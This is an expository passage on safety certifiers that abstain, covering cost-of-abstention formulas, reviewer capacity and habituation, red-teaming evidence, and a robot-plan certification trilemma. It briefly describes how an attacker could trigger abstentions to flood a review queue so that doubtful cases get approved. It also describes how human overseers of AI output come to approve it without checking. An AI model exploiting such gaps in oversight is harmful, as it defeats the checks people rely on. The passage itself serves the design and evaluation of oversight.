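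Even a single method's abstention rate varies. Pérez-Acle's methods abstained far more often when the rule was about leaking a secret than when it was about a forbidden act. The 57% figure covers only programs whose true status was known. A fair comparison requires the same cases, the same specification and the same tolerance for error.

### What a verdict saves

We can also judge a certifier by what it saves. Suppose that without it, every case goes to the fallback at a cost of F. With it, each case costs K to test. A share c of cases gets a verdict, a share q of those verdicts is wrong, and each wrong verdict causes a loss of L. The other cases still go to the fallback. The average cost per case changes from F to K + (1 − c)F + cqL, so

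saving per case = c(F − qL) − K

The term in brackets is the value of one verdict, which is the review it avoids minus the expected loss from its mistakes. As an example, we use F = 20, L = 10,000 and K = 1.

| Conditional error q | Expected loss per verdict | Coverage above which the test pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5% |
| 0.001 | 10 | 10% |
| 0.0015 | 15 | 20% |
| 0.0018 | 18 | 50% |
| 0.002 | 20 | Never |

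There is therefore no single abstention rate above which a certifier becomes useless. A test that abstains on 85% of cases still saves 0.5 per case if its error is 0.001, whereas a test that abstains on only 10% loses 1 per case if its error is 0.002.

More coverage can also make a certifier worse. Suppose a test covers 30% of cases with an error of 0.0005, which saves 3.5 per case. The operator then loosens the threshold to cover another 20% of cases, where the error is 0.004. Each extra verdict avoids a review worth 20 but adds an expected loss of 40, so the overall saving of 3.5 per case becomes a loss of 0.5.

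If testing costs almost nothing, a verdict is worthwhile as long as a mistake costs less than 1/q reviews. For ChestLink, a missed finding must cost less than about 190 reviews at Oulu's error rate and less than 13 at Copenhagen's. Copenhagen counted minor findings as errors, so its average miss was probably less serious.

### What happens to the undecided cases

The formula assumes that the fallback always has room, costs the same for every case and never makes a mistake.

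The capacity to review abstentions is often limited. Li cites a median of 20 to 30 alerts per hour for a security analyst. At 25 an hour, an analyst gets through 200 in an eight-hour day. If a company receives 5,000 alerts a day, it needs about four analysts to review the abstentions when its certifier abstains on 15% of alerts, and 23 when it abstains on 90%. With only three analysts and a 15% abstention rate, the backlog would grow by 150 alerts a day.

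Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, include the backlog in the penalty for abstaining. In their model, a language model answers queries or passes them to experts, and each query waiting for an expert adds a penalty every round. If that penalty is 1 and the experts finish one query per round, the total is 55 for a queue of ten and 210 for a queue of twenty. The penalty for one more abstention therefore depends on how many queries are already waiting. In tests on medical exam questions, ignoring the queue did no harm while the experts kept up, but it led to large penalties once they fell behind.

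When the queue in this model is full, the system has to use the language model's answer, however doubtful it is. A safety certifier that worked this way would approve unsupported cases when its reviewers were busiest. An attacker who could trigger abstentions might fill the queue on purpose. Operators therefore need another rule for a full queue, such as blocking the case until someone has reviewed it.

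Review costs also vary between cases, and certifiers tend to settle the easy ones. Suppose review costs 20 per case on average, but the half of the cases that a certifier clears would have cost 8 each. The other half cost 32 each and still need review. The fallback cost then falls by 4 per case, averaged over all cases, although the formula with F = 20 gives 10. F should therefore be the average review cost of the cases that the certifier clears.

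A certifier can save more if reviewers also make mistakes. If reviewers would have made the same costly mistake on a share r of the cases that the certifier clears, the saving becomes c(F + rL − qL) − K. With r = 0.001, a certifier with an error of 0.002 saves money above 10% coverage, whereas it never would if reviewers were perfect. *ConfTriage* (2026) describes a system for assessing lung nodules. Its guarantee limits the combined error on the cases the system keeps and those it passes to a specialist, so it counts the specialist's mistakes too.

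### Reviewers who stop looking

A certifier may make reviewers less careful. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) warns that when software handles more of the work, its operators can learn to approve the rest without thinking. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar decline under repeated approval requests, which can begin long before any visible failure. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) expects the volume of AI output to overwhelm reviewers well before the output becomes too hard for experts to understand.

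These are mostly arguments drawn from older research on automation, and there is little direct evidence about AI certifiers. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026) looked for habituation among people doing AI code review. It found signs of habituation in reviewers' behavior, but not the expected decline in the language of their reviews. A manager who read only the comments might therefore miss the problem.

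Abstention can also mislead a careful reviewer. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested clinicians who saw an AI system's predictions about pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. The researchers chose 28 of the 135 predictions, with an average accuracy of 10%, that the system could withhold. Withholding them reduced the harm from trusting the AI too much, but clinicians missed more cases of disease. Some may have taken the missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong. The researchers used the correct answers to choose what to withhold, so a real certifier would abstain less accurately.

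One remedy is to send reviewers some of the cases the software has already handled, as *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* proposes. This keeps reviewers in practice and can reveal false clearances. Re-checking 5% of the cleared cases adds 0.05cF to the cost, or 0.5 per case at 50% coverage with F = 20. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) instead models how people's performance changes as their workload builds up, and sets a minimum and a maximum for the work they receive.

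### A single decision

A developer deciding whether to release one model can't average over many cases, so the most useful figure is the chance that the test would clear that model if it were safe.

The test in the first section requires 299 trials without a failure to certify a failure rate below 1%. A model with a failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, passes only 22% of the time. To have a 95% chance of passing, a model would need a failure rate about 58 times lower than the limit. A longer test, with about 3,140 trials and up to 22 failures allowed, would pass the 0.5% model 95% of the time while still passing a model at the limit only 5% of the time.

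A developer also learns less from an abstention when the test is short. Suppose a model is either at half the limit or exactly at the limit. If the short test clears it, the odds that it is at half the limit rise by a factor of 4.4, but if the test abstains, those odds fall by only 18%. With the long test, a clearance raises the odds 19-fold and an abstention lowers them by about the same factor.

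Kaur makes a similar point about *red teaming*, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. Suppose a method would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A single failed attempt then multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. Testers using a fixed list of prompts would need about 4,400 of them to get equally strong evidence for distinguishing a harm rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. A method that succeeds against 90% of both safe and unsafe models doesn't help testers tell them apart, despite its high success rate.

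Developers rarely know these percentages, because they have no large collection of models known to be safe. They can at least run the test on old models that could not plausibly cause the harm. If the test fails to clear those, it is unlikely to clear a new one.

### A trilemma for robot plans

Robots often learn in simulation, and a real machine never behaves exactly like its simulator. Before a robot carries out a plan, meaning a fixed series of commands, its operator may want proof that it won't hit anything. In *Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study how far a few measurements of the real machine can provide this proof. Each measurement records what the machine did in one step from one state. The certifier uses the measurements to compute a *tube*, a set of positions the robot could occupy at each step, and approves the plan if the tube avoids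 every obstacle.

They prove that if a plan passes through conditions nobody has measured, no certifier can have all of these properties:

- **Soundness:** the tube contains the path of every machine that fits the measurements.
- **Informativeness:** the tube has a finite width.
- **Weak assumptions:** the machine may behave in any way where nobody has measured it.

The proof uses two imaginary machines that fit every measurement but behave differently at one unmeasured point on the path. One ends up a distance *a* to the left of the expected position, and the other the same distance to the right. The certifier gets the same data for both, so it must return the same tube, which must be at least 2*a* wide to contain both positions. The measurements put no limit on *a*, so no finite tube is wide enough. A sound certifier must therefore abstain or make an assumption.

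Huang and colleagues' own certifier, ForeReach, requires its user to assume a limit on how quickly the difference between the machine and the simulator can change from one state to another. The measurements can contradict this limit but can't confirm it.

In tests on a simulated vehicle, ForeReach's certified recall on plans through a well-measured corridor rose from 49.0% with 25 measurements to 98.3% with 400. With the same 400 measurements, it abstained on every plan that entered an unmeasured region, so the abstention rate depended almost entirely on which plans it received. We would want both results from a sound certifier.

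A simpler method, which applied one error estimate everywhere, abstained too little. In another simulation it cleared every plan that entered an unmeasured region, and half of those plans were unsafe. On the vehicle, more data made its tubes less reliable. With 25 measurements, they contained the true path for 42.2% of plans that entered unmeasured regions, but with 400 they did so for only 4.5%. The new measurements all came from the corridor, so they narrowed the tubes without adding information about the regions these plans entered.

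ForeReach's certified recall also depended on where the measurements were taken. When a learned policy produced the plans, moving 400 measurements to the regions those plans visited raised recall from 69.5% to 97.1%.

ForeReach is sound only if the limit its user supplies is correct. In one test, the difference between machine and simulator changed about 32 times faster than the stated limit allowed. None of the measurements contradicted the limit, and ForeReach cleared a plan that hit an obstacle.

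The theorem covers only this kind of robot planning, but other certifiers face a similar choice. Conformal methods give usable answers by assuming exchangeability, and inability arguments assume that the proxy tasks are no harder than causing the real harm. Data can cast doubt on these assumptions but can't fully establish them for future cases.

### Four ways to abstain less

Spending more computation or collecting more data leaves the guarantee intact, as ForeReach's corridor plans show, but it takes time and money and doesn't always help. Tumlin and colleagues ran three methods on 20 problems for the networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. The times in the table appear to leave out runs that reached the 15-minute limit.

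| Method | Proved | Refuted | No verdict | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very rough bounds | 1 | 2 | 17 | 0.3 seconds |
| Tighter bounds | 10 | 3 | 7 | 0.7 seconds |
| Exact analysis | 8 | 3 | 9 | 58 seconds |

Tighter bounds produced nine more proofs and took less than half a second longer per problem. Exact analysis took far longer and produced two fewer proofs, because it timed out on nine problems.

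Another option is to redesign the system so that it is easier to check. Ladner and colleagues describe a tool, ReluSplitter, that does the opposite. It makes more of a network's ReLUs unstable, so the network is harder to verify even though it computes the same function. Abstention therefore depends partly on how engineers build a network, not only on what it computes. Certified training makes networks easier to verify but less accurate. The Linux kernel's program verifier has a different drawback, which is that it rejects some safe programs because it can't prove them safe. Redesign also does little to help someone who must assess another company's finished model.

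Narrowing the specification can raise coverage sharply. Tumlin and colleagues checked whether two small networks that classify people from census data treat similar people alike. The certifier cleared the networks' decisions for 22% and 27% of people when a person's details could vary by up to 0.10 on the method's scale, and for 87% and 86% when they could vary by only 0.01. Coverage rose for the same networks because the certificates no longer covered larger differences between people. Similarly, when a developer raises the threshold in a capability test, as Anthropic did in February 2026, a clearance no longer covers abilities between the old threshold and the new one.

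A narrow specification does little harm if something else keeps the system within it. Pérez-Acle gives the example of Ethereum, a blockchain that sets a computing budget for every transaction. A program that exceeds its budget stops, so nobody needs to know what it would have done later.

The remaining option is to weaken the guarantee. Tumlin and colleagues used sampling to check an object detector, a type of network that can be too large for exact analysis. With 99.9% confidence, at least 99.9% of inputs drawn in the same way as the sample produce outputs within the computed range. They settled all three problems they tried, using 9,230 calibration samples and about two minutes for each. But up to one input in a thousand may produce an output outside the range. That may be acceptable for random camera noise, but an attacker would search for those inputs.

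### What a certifier's report should include

A reader who sees only that coverage has risen can't tell which of these changes caused it, or what it cost. A useful report gives:

- the exact specification, and any assumptions that the data can't confirm;
- the source of the cases, and whether anyone removed easy or hard ones;
- how many cases the test declared safe, showed to be unsafe and left undecided, with the cause of each abstention. In ForeReach, a plan that leaves the measured region may need more measurements, while a plan whose tube touches an obstacle may need a different route;
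- coverage and conditional error together, each with a confidence bound, and any minimum action rate that the operator requires;
- certified recall, or a lower limit if nobody knows which undecided cases are safe. With 60 cases declared safe and 15 undecided, a sound test has a certified recall of at least 80%;
- for a one-off decision, the chance of clearance at several levels of true risk, including one just inside the limit;
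- the cost of the test and the assumed loss from a wrong verdict, which the verification competition sets at 15 times the reward for a correct one;
- how many undecided cases the fallback can handle, how long they wait and how often reviewers get them wrong;
- every known false certificate, and how thoroughly anyone has searched for others.

The published counts for ChestLink in Copenhagen are enough to calculate coverage, conditional error and certified recall. They also show how hard the remaining work was, since 78% of the 1,399 films left to the radiologists were abnormal. A hospital would still need its own figures for the cost of a review and the harm from a missed finding to decide whether the software is worth using.
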